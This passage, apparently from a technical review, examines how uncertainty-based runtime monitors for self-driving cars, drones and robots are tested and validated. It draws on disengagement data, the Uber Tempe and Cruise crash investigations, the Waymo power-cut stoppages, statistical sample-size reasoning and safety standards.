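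When a test driver takes over, the report also doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. The entry could be the same whether the driver braked two seconds before the car would have hit a cyclist or two seconds before it would have braked by itself.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) separates passive disengagements, which the car starts after detecting a fault or danger, from active ones, which the driver starts although the car has detected no problem. An active disengagement may be a confident failure, but the car could instead have been unsure of its next action without triggering its fault detection, or the driver could have been overcautious.

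### What happens around a takeover

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Counting every takeover as a failure would have included many ordinary manoeuvres, in which the driver took over to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light. Wang and Zhou excluded these and the unclear cases, which left 6,206 takeovers, or 38%.

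In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged. A monitor that uses the car's motion just before a disengagement may therefore be detecting the driver's own braking or steering.

The danger often grew after the driver took over. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 78.5% of the 2,031 takeovers in which the gap was still closing, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

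Wang and Zhou also looked for a sign that a takeover was coming. They fitted a model of human braking to 822 cases in which the driver kept following the same vehicle. They then used the model to simulate what a human would have done over one second of the assisted driving before each takeover. A takeover was more likely when the car closed in on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the remaining gap, than the simulated human would have. The comparison cases, in which the system stayed engaged, came from the same drives and had similar starting speeds.

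This measure compares the system's driving with a human's, so it doesn't show how unsure the system was. The recordings include some relevant signals, such as commanded acceleration and the estimated probability of each lane line. But in about two-thirds of the clips a factory-installed system was driving, and the recordings don't contain that system's internal data on which vehicle it was following.

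### Predicting takeovers from recorded drives

The best-documented attempt to predict takeovers of self-driving test cars began with *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2020), which used three months of data from BMW research vehicles. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) extended the work to six months of driving on city roads and highways around Munich, with 2,549 disengagements.

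Kuhn trained neural networks to distinguish the ten seconds before each disengagement from ten-second stretches of undisturbed driving, using equal numbers of each. One network used only the car's speed, steering angle, rate of turning, and forward and sideways acceleration. A second used the car's planned paths, an approach that Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2021) had introduced in *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*. A third used camera images.

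| Input | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Motion | 78.8% |
| Planned paths | 79.6% |
| Camera images | 85.1% |
| All three | 89.1% |

Guessing would give 50%. The combined monitor still recognised more than 86% of disengagements seven seconds in advance, with a false-alarm rate of just under 15%. That is a long lead time, but the false-alarm rate is too high for everyday use. An hour of undisturbed driving contains 360 ten-second stretches, so a 15% rate would mean about 54 false alarms an hour.

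None of these networks measured decision uncertainty directly, but the vehicles' rate of turning fluctuated more before disengagements than in undisturbed driving. Kuhn interprets this as more erratic driving, and it resembles the drone's wavering in Khatiri and colleagues' simulations. Leaving out the rate of turning lowered the motion network's accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, more than leaving out any other measurement.

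But the cars also slowed down before disengagements and turned left more. The network seems to have learned to associate slow driving with disengagements, because it tended to raise false alarms when the car was slow and to miss disengagements when the car was fast. Busy junctions could explain these patterns, since cars slow down and turn there and may also need more help. Kuhn would have had to compare disengagements with successful drives through similar junctions to separate erratic driving from the difficulty of the location.

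The definition of failure causes another problem. Kuhn counted disengagements that the car triggered as well as those that safety drivers triggered. A car of this kind may disengage when another vehicle comes too close or when its own confidence in a detected object falls below a minimum. A monitor that predicts the car's own disengagements is predicting another monitor's alarm, so any link between uncertainty and "failure" is partly true by definition.

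Kuhn also summarises an earlier experiment by Fridman and colleagues that came closer to measuring uncertainty on real roads. They ran a separate steering network alongside Tesla's Autopilot and raised an alarm when the two steering angles differed by more than a set amount. The alarm predicted Autopilot's disengagements five seconds ahead with 90% accuracy, but this figure is hard to interpret without the base rate of disengagements. The two systems worked like a two-member ensemble, although a large difference could also mean that the second network was wrong.

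In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018), Hecker, Dai and Van Gool recorded where a driving model's choices differed from those of human drivers, instead of using takeovers. They trained a second network to predict these differences, and according to Kuhn, it could predict large differences in steering two seconds ahead. This avoids the problem of hidden outcomes, but a model that steers differently from a human isn't necessarily steering dangerously.

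Later work has tried to find the cause of each disengagement. In *DRARL* (2025), a generative model produces 1,000 possible future states for each object near the car, and a program checks whether the object's real behaviour was unusual compared with them. In one case, a pedestrian whom the model expected to give way sped up instead. This method detects unexpected behaviour by other road users, which can make a plan fail even when the car was certain of it. The method depends on forecasts that cover what people really do, and Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *DriveOddsBench* that models that generate video of future traffic underestimate their own uncertainty.

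### The 2018 collision in Tempe

Accident investigations give far more detail about single events. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the car's software classified her and where it expected her to go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
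|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
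| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian, because its design didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the classification changed. After each change, it treated her as a new object with no history, even though she was walking steadily. It also assumed that unknown objects would stay still, so uncertainty about what an object was led to a definite prediction that it wouldn't move.

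The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. She had been looking down until about a second before impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

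The changing classifications were a visible sign of uncertainty, and they came early enough to be useful. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. At 2.7 seconds before impact, the classification had already changed several times and the car still had about 50 metres to go. When the software detected the emergency, only about 21 metres remained.

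But this uncertainty was about what the object was, and it hardly affected the car's decisions. The car held 44 to 45 miles per hour while the classification changed back and forth, and it didn't plan to steer around the object until the last 1.5 seconds. A detector like Superialist, which looks for wavering commands, would probably have found nothing unusual until it was too late, so a monitor would have had to check the classifications to detect the uncertainty in time.

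The case can't show how reliable such a monitor would be. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash, and the NTSB's account doesn't give the number of trips on which classifications changed in the same way. If such changes occurred on one trip in 100, an alarm based on them would have sounded on about 500 trips before the fatal one. The NTSB's timeline also gives only the chosen classification at each moment, without probabilities, so nobody can calculate entropy from it.

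Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to let the car brake up to its set limits even when braking could only make a collision less severe. With the first change, the software made better use of uncertain classifications without needing an alarm.

### The 2023 Cruise collision

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then drove about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published an investigation that includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

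Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided the second collision either. The car would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, at about the moment when the pedestrian landed in its lane. An attentive human would not, however, have driven on afterwards without finding out what had happened. The car did so because of a chain of errors:

1. Its tracking of the pedestrian became intermittent after the first collision. Just before the second, the laser sensors that the collision software relied on could detect only her raised leg.
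2. The software used this poor tracking data to work out where the impact had occurred. It wrongly concluded that something had hit the side of the car.
3. For a side impact, the car's programmed response was to pull over to the outermost lane. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map meant that the software didn't accept its position as a suitable place to stop. It therefore moved forward, reaching 7.7 miles per hour.

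The car began moving again 1.83 seconds after hitting the pedestrian, almost as soon as it had stopped. This quick restart makes the case a plausible example of a confident failure, but the public version of Exponent's analysis has large redactions, and the published findings don't establish how confident the software was that the impact had come from the side.

Here too there was an earlier sign of trouble, the intermittent tracking. A monitor for tracking quality might have rejected the side-impact finding and kept the car where it was, but Exponent did not test this. A different kind of check finally stopped the car. One rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and 5.8 seconds after the collision the software treated the mismatch as a malfunction and ordered an immediate stop. The car came to rest three seconds later.

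In this case, pulling over caused further harm, although it was meant to be the cautious response because it takes a car out of traffic. A monitor that had detected the car's uncertainty and responded by pulling it over would have caused the same harm.

Both investigations began because someone was badly hurt. They can show which signals came before a collision, but they don't include the many drives on which the same signals may have appeared without a collision.

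### When a whole fleet asks for help

Commercial driverless cars have no safety driver to take over, so a car may have to stop or contact remote staff when its decision uncertainty is high. A single car waiting a few seconds for a reply on a quiet street may cause little disruption. But the power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 put many cars in the same uncertain situation at once.

The power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo acknowledged that its cars had requested confirmation at dark traffic signals faster than its staff could respond. The company then suspended its service, had its cars pull over and returned them to their depots in groups, partly to avoid obstructing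 emergency vehicles.

Suppose a fleet has ten remote workers who each take 30 seconds to answer a car's request for help, so together they can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day, 10 requests arrive each minute and cars hardly wait. During a power cut, 25 arrive each minute, and the backlog grows by 5 a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach a worker. A threshold for requesting help that works for one car can therefore fail for a fleet when many cars become uncertain for the same reason, even if each request is reasonable.

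A stop that is safe for one car can also make the situation worse by blocking others. Some of the robotaxis did this, according to a commentary published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law. Staff may then need to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

Waymo's requests are among the few signs of machine uncertainty that a company has publicly described in a commercial fleet, but they provide almost no evidence about whether uncertainty predicts danger. Waymo doesn't report how many of its cars' crossings at dark signals involved a request, how often the staff's answer differed from what the car would have done, or whether crossings with a request were riskier than those without. The harm it describes is congestion caused by cars waiting for answers, which doesn't show that those cars were about to make dangerous choices.

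Waymo responded by trying to make its cars less uncertain. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that the company was updating its whole fleet to give cars more information about regional power cuts. Waymo expects this to let them cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively", and describes its old rules for requesting confirmation as a precaution from its early deployment. Fewer requests would shorten delays with little loss of safety if staff nearly always confirmed what the car had already planned, but could remove a useful safeguard if staff sometimes corrected a dangerous plan. Waymo could find out which was the case by comparing its cars' original plans with the answers they received.

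## How such a warning signal is validated

A score that predicted danger in one study may not predict it on another robot, or on the same robot in another place. A team that wants to use uncertainty as a proxy for danger therefore has to validate it by showing, on new data, that it predicts a particular kind of danger in the conditions where the robot will work. The order of the steps matters, because choices made after seeing the results can make a useless signal look good:

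1. Define the unsafe event and the operating conditions.
2. Label danger without reference to uncertainty.
3. Decide whether to count windows of time, whole runs or unsafe events.
4. Separate the data by scenario, so that no test scenario also appears in training or calibration.
5. Fix the alarm threshold.
6. Run the test, and report missed failures, false alarms and lead time.
7. Repeat the test after every change to the system or its surroundings.

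### Defining and labelling the danger

An unsafe event needs a definition that a computer can apply to a log, such as "the drone comes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle". Operating conditions need equally definite limits. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) set such limits for a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and within fixed ranges of angle, in clear daylight, with one marked runway fully in view. Of their 12,212 training images, 64% met the limits on position and angle, and they dropped the rest.

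The danger labels must not depend on the uncertainty score. In the drone study, the same people judged both safety and certainty from the same plots, which could have exaggerated the link between the two. Labelling danger with a fixed distance rule avoids this problem. Where a case needs human judgement, the person judging danger shouldn't see the score or the commands used to calculate it.

Treating every novel input as dangerous is a poor way to validate a warning signal. When Dario and colleagues added mild random noise to their test images, the network made errors on 32% of them. A novelty monitor that checked properties such as brightness and saturation rejected all the images the network got wrong, but also nearly all the ones it got right. If the team had counted every noisy image as a failure, the monitor would have looked almost perfect.

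### Windows, runs and events

A monitor's detection rate can be high or low depending on whether the team counts dangerous time windows or dangerous events. Suppose a drone spends 60 seconds too close to a wall on one flight and one second too close on each of five others. A monitor that detects only the long episode catches 60 of the 65 dangerous one-second windows (92%) but only one of the six events (17%).

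Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, found a large difference of this kind in a driving simulator. In 53 runs, most with a disturbed camera image, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or an object appeared too suddenly to be plausible. Counted by image, it caught 76% of the pedestrian detector's errors and raised false alarms on 9% of the other images. Counted by run, the results were much worse. Without the monitor, 15% of the runs included a collision. The monitor prevented only half of these collisions, and it reduced the car's driving time by 80%, because a single alarm ended a run.

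Whole runs or separate events are usually better units than time windows for counting missed failures and false alarms, but windows are still useful for measuring when an alarm starts.

### Separating the data and fixing the threshold

Images of one runway look much alike, so a network tested on a runway it was trained on may simply recognise it. Dario and colleagues therefore split their data by runway, using 22 runways for training, 5 for validation and 79 others for the main test. The equivalent is to split drone data by obstacle course and robot arm data by task.

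Thresholds can also fail on new scenarios. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the threshold of a learned monitor to give false alarms in 5% of successful validation runs. On tasks held out for testing, the false-alarm rate averaged 26.5%, so reporting only the 5% target would have understated it by a factor of about five.

The team should choose the threshold, window length and uncertainty measure before it looks at the test results. Several studies of cars and robot arms instead reported the settings that worked best on their test failures. If a team tries 20 worthless scores that are independent of each other, each with a 5% chance of appearing to work, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to work.

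The team should report the share of all failures that had a warning early enough to act on, along with the full range of lead times. An average lead time over the correct alarms leaves out failures that had no warning and can hide short lead times.

### What the signal has to beat

An uncertainty monitor is worth its cost only if it predicts danger better than simpler alarms on the same runs. Each of these alarms tests a different explanation for the monitor's success:

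| Simple alarm | What could explain the monitor's success |
|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest obstacle | Uncertainty rises only because an obstacle is near |
| Speed | The robot slows down or speeds up in dangerous places |
| Novelty of the input | The network reacts to unfamiliar images, whether or not they are dangerous |
| Elapsed time | Failed runs last longer than successful ones |
| Random alarms at the same rate | A monitor that sounds often catches some failures by luck |

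Random alarms are the easiest baseline to beat, but published results don't always beat them by much. An alarm that rejects a random 20% of images will catch about 20% of the errors. The table below uses Dario and colleagues' results on ordinary test images, where the runway detector made errors on about 20% of the images. The comparison with random alarms is calculated from their figures.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Errors that random alarms would catch |
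|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions (position and angle) | 20.5% | 23% | 20.5% |
| Novelty of the image | 19.1% | 20% | 19.1% |
| The detector's internal values | 10.6% | 20% | 10.6% |
| All three together | 40.8% | 48% | 40.8% |

Only the monitor that used the detector's internal values was clearly better than chance. It raised an alarm when values in the network's last layer fell outside the ranges seen in correct detections. Dario and colleagues put dropout and ensembles in the same broad family of monitors but tested neither.

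A fixed time limit can also outperform a monitor. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested a rule that stopped every unfinished run at step 168, regardless of what the robot was doing. The rule added an estimated 0.0038 resets per completed task, compared with 0.0835 for their progress monitor, even though the monitor separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUC of 0.979.

### Testing what uncertainty adds

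Beating each simple alarm separately isn't enough, because distance and speed together might predict danger as well as uncertainty does. To test for added information, the team can build one predictor from all the simple measurements and another that also includes uncertainty. A common form is logistic regression, where p is the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state in the next few seconds:

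ln[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁ × distance + b₂ × speed + b₃ × novelty + b₄ × time + b₅ × uncertainty

The team estimates the b values from the training scenarios. If b₅ is 0.7 and uncertainty is measured in bits, each extra bit roughly doubles the odds of danger for a robot at the same distance, speed, novelty and time. If b₅ is close to zero, uncertainty adds little to the prediction. This formula may be too simple, so the team should also try a more flexible predictor.

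The deciding test compares a predictor that uses uncertainty with a simpler one that doesn't, on new scenarios. Suppose both have thresholds that give a 5% false-alarm rate. Of 100 new failures, the simpler predictor catches 60 and the one with uncertainty catches 70. The one with uncertainty catches 14 failures that the simpler one misses, and misses 4 that the simpler one catches. If uncertainty made no difference, either predictor would be equally likely to be the one that caught each of those 18 failures, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would happen about 3% of the time. The improvement is probably real, as long as the failures are independent. If most of the 14 came from one obstacle course, the evidence would be much weaker.

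Another check is to shuffle the uncertainty scores among moments with similar distance, speed, novelty and elapsed time. If the predictor works equally well with shuffled scores, uncertainty wasn't contributing to the prediction. Ayotunde and colleagues found that adding uncertainty slightly improved a predictor for the drone, but that predictor otherwise used only heading and position, so the test doesn't show whether uncertainty would improve a predictor that already used distance from obstacles.

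### How many failures a test needs

A monitor that misses no failures in a small test may still have a high miss rate. If its true miss rate is m, the probability that it catches all of n independent failures is:

(1 − m)ⁿ

With a miss rate of 1%, this probability falls below 5% at 299 failures. A team that tests about 300 failures and misses none can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true miss rate is below 1%. A quick approximation is that the upper limit is 3/n. If the monitor misses one or two failures, the test has to be larger:

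| Failures missed in the test | Needed to show a miss rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

Few physical experiments come close to these numbers. Farid and colleagues' monitor caught all 11 would-be crashes of a real drone, but 11 is too few to show that its miss rate is below 10%.

If 1 run in 1,000 becomes unsafe, collecting 299 failures takes about 299,000 ordinary runs. Teams can collect failures faster in scenarios designed to provoke them, and the resulting miss rate is valid for failures of that kind. However, they have to measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary runs, because provoked scenarios contain far more difficult moments than normal operation. Showing a false-alarm rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 safe runs without an alarm.

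### When runs resemble each other

These numbers assume that every failure is a separate piece of evidence, which isn't true of repeated flights on one course, as in the drone study. A standard correction gives the effective sample size, where n is the number of failures, k the number per scenario and ρ the correlation between the monitor's results within a scenario:

effective sample = n / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

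Suppose a team records 300 failures, ten on each of 30 courses, and the monitor catches them all.

| Correlation within a course | Effective number of failures | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

If a test produces no misses, the team can't use it to estimate the correlation between misses. The team has to assume a value or, more cautiously, count each scenario once.

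Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured the effect of such grouping on their own results. Their altered robot tasks were all variants of ten basic ones. When they treated runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the penalty of using the progress monitor was 0.029 to 0.139 resets. When they grouped the runs by basic task, it widened to 0.023 to 0.279. The second interval is 2.3 times as wide, roughly what a fifth as many independent runs would give. They warn that even this interval may be too narrow, because ten groups are few.

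### Scoring the monitor and the system together

Recall and the false-alarm rate describe the alarm, but operators also need to know what happens to the machine. Guerin and colleagues proposed three measures for this, each an average over the test scenarios:

- Safety gain is the system's safety with the monitor minus its safety without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety the system would have if its perception were perfect, minus its safety with the monitor.
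- Availability cost is the progress the system makes on its task without the monitor, minus its progress with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard without the monitor. In the simplest case, each alarm prevents the failure it warns of and each false alarm loses one run. The invented delivery robot, whose monitor warned of 8 of 10 unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 18 safe ones, would then have a safety gain of 0.08, a residual hazard of 0.02 and an availability cost of 0.18. But if braking at every alarm prevents four unsafe runs and causes six others, as in the earlier calculation, the safety gain is −0.02 and the residual hazard is 0.12, even though recall and the false-alarm rate are unchanged.

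Guerin and colleagues found a similar contrast for a drone choosing an emergency landing site. A monitor checked each candidate site for hazards such as roads and buildings. It removed 80% of the hazard when judged site by site, but about a third when judged by where the drone would land. Rejecting a good site can be dangerous, because if no other site is acceptable, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

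The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes how to measure a safety monitor's effects in a simulator. Evaluators run the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the accidents it prevented and the unnecessary interventions it caused.

### A monitor with a low cost and no measured benefit

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, used the three measures to evaluate a monitor that predicts when a car's object detector will miss something. The monitor learns readable rules about conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast. The rules are "fuzzy", meaning a situation can belong partly to a category. The monitor doesn't measure decision uncertainty, but the evaluation shows why all three measures are necessary. The table gives the results for dangerous errors, where the detector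 missed a stopped car ahead.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Naive Bayes (a simple statistical classifier) | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 |
| Random alarms | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |

The fuzzy monitor interrupted the car least, but it caught none of the dangerous errors and left the highest residual hazard. Salvi and colleagues argue that there was little safety left to gain, because they tested the monitor only in conditions where the detector was already reliable. According to the study's abstract, however, the monitor "achieved a better increase in safety" than others while maintaining availability.

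The neural network caught about 85% of the dangerous errors, but it raised an alarm on about 77% of the images. Random alarms at the same rate would have caught about 77% of the errors. The random monitor in the table raised an alarm on about 43% of the images, much less often than the neural network and far more often than the fuzzy rules, so it isn't a fair comparison for either.

The sample was also small. A residual hazard of 0.0050 corresponds to no more than 13 of the 2,626 validation images, and a monitor that catches none of 13 errors could still have a true recall of up to 21%. Safety gain and residual hazard should also add up to the same total for every monitor tested on the same images. Here the totals range from 0.0038 to 0.0057, so the comparison is only approximate.

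### Combining uncertainty with operating conditions

High uncertainty may matter more in fog than in sunshine. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, combine the two in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables with a table of probabilities for each. They designed it for a car that parks itself and must not hit pedestrians:

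1. Engineers start from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace its causes back to measurable conditions, such as fog, lighting and speed.
2. They turn each cause into a variable in the network. Experts fill in the probabilities, which the team can later refine with simulation data.
3. They add the object detector's uncertainty, measured with Monte Carlo dropout, along with variables for how well the training and test data cover the conditions.
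4. While the car drives, the monitor enters the current conditions and calculates the probability that the detector is working correctly.

Suppose, for example, that when dropout uncertainty is low, the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in clear air and 10% in fog. If the car's sensors indicate a 70% chance of fog, the probability of a miss is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 1% = 7.3%. If the miss rates at high uncertainty are 5% and 40%, the probability rises to 29.5%. Moving from low to high uncertainty therefore raises the miss rate by 4 percentage points in clear air and 30 in fog.

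Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran the network in the CARLA simulator in changing weather, where it produced a confidence value as the car drove. This was a proof of concept, and they report no test of whether low confidence came before missed pedestrians. The network's probabilities need such a test, especially where they come from expert opinion, and operating limits learned from simulations need testing too. For the same light and visibility, one published set of rules accepts speeds up to about 44 kilometres an hour, rejects speeds between about 44 and 57, and accepts higher speeds if the rain isn't too heavy. A gap like that is more likely to come from sparse data than from the car's real abilities.

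To find out what uncertainty contributes, a team could remove the dropout variable and compare the two networks' predictions on new scenarios.

### After a change

Guerin and colleagues stress that their measures apply only to one model in one set of conditions. An alarm threshold is just as specific and may stop working after retraining or in new surroundings.

After retraining, the team has to run the new controller through the scenarios again, search for new failures and reset the monitor's threshold using new ordinary runs. Replaying the old failures isn't enough, because the new controller may handle those situations well and fail in others where nobody has tested the monitor.

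Between tests, the alarm rate can show that something has changed. If a team sets the threshold to give false alarms in 1% of safe runs, it should expect about 10 in the next 1,000. A count of 30 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Missed failures are harder to notice this way because they are rare and raise no alarm.

### Assurance cases and standards

Validation results usually form part of an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. Salvi and colleagues made such a case for the danger of hitting a stopped car. They estimated that the detector missed something in about 23% of images in the permitted conditions. They assumed that every miss causes a crash and that a stopped car appears every 500 metres. At 40 kilometres an hour and ten images a second, that is about 0.0022 stopped cars per image. Multiplying this by 23% gives 0.00051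 crashes per image.

That limit would allow a crash about every three minutes. It is so high partly because the assumption about misses is deliberately pessimistic. In Salvi and colleagues' example, the car's tracking software loses a vehicle only after nine misses in a row, and a crash requires five more misses. They leave it to a safety expert to judge whether the result is acceptable.

A validated monitor could lower such a limit. If it prevented 80% of the crashes, the limit would fall to a fifth of its value. But the 80% would have to hold for this particular danger in these conditions, and a recall measured across all kinds of failure wouldn't be enough to show that.

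The US standard UL 4600 centres on an argument of this kind, called a safety case. For road vehicles, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), provides a general framework for the argument and guidance on testing. It applies to both driver assistance and self-driving, and covers hazards caused by a system's inadequate specification or performance, as when a working camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian. ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken sensor.

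ISO 21448 has clauses on setting acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, restricting a function, handing over control, and testing in known and unknown scenarios. No heading in the full contents list of ISO's 2021 draft mentions runtime monitors. The draft does include a clause on what to observe once vehicles are in operation and how to resolve problems. An annex gives an example of how to define and validate an acceptable rate of false activations for automatic emergency braking. Any uncertainty alarm that can brake a car needs a similar limit on false activations.

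The 2022 edition is still current. ISO is preparing a second edition, which was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

### What engineers have used in practice

Evidence on how developers monitor running systems is limited and old. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey, conducted from April to June 2019, of people who had worked on autonomous systems or related software. Only 34 respondents answered the question about monitoring a system while it runs. The most common methods were checking that variables stay within set ranges (29%), monitoring requirements (21%) and checking that commanded actions had the intended results (16%).

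Respondents could choose several methods, and the percentages are probably shares of all answers, not of people. Uncertainty and novelty weren't among the three most common methods, which isn't surprising for that period and group. About 40% of those who named their industry worked on space systems and 9% on cars. Machine learning accounted for 12% of the autonomous components respondents described.

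When a monitor found a violation, the most common response was to notify a human operator (30%), followed by handing control to one (20%). Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues are repeating the survey to see how practice has changed.
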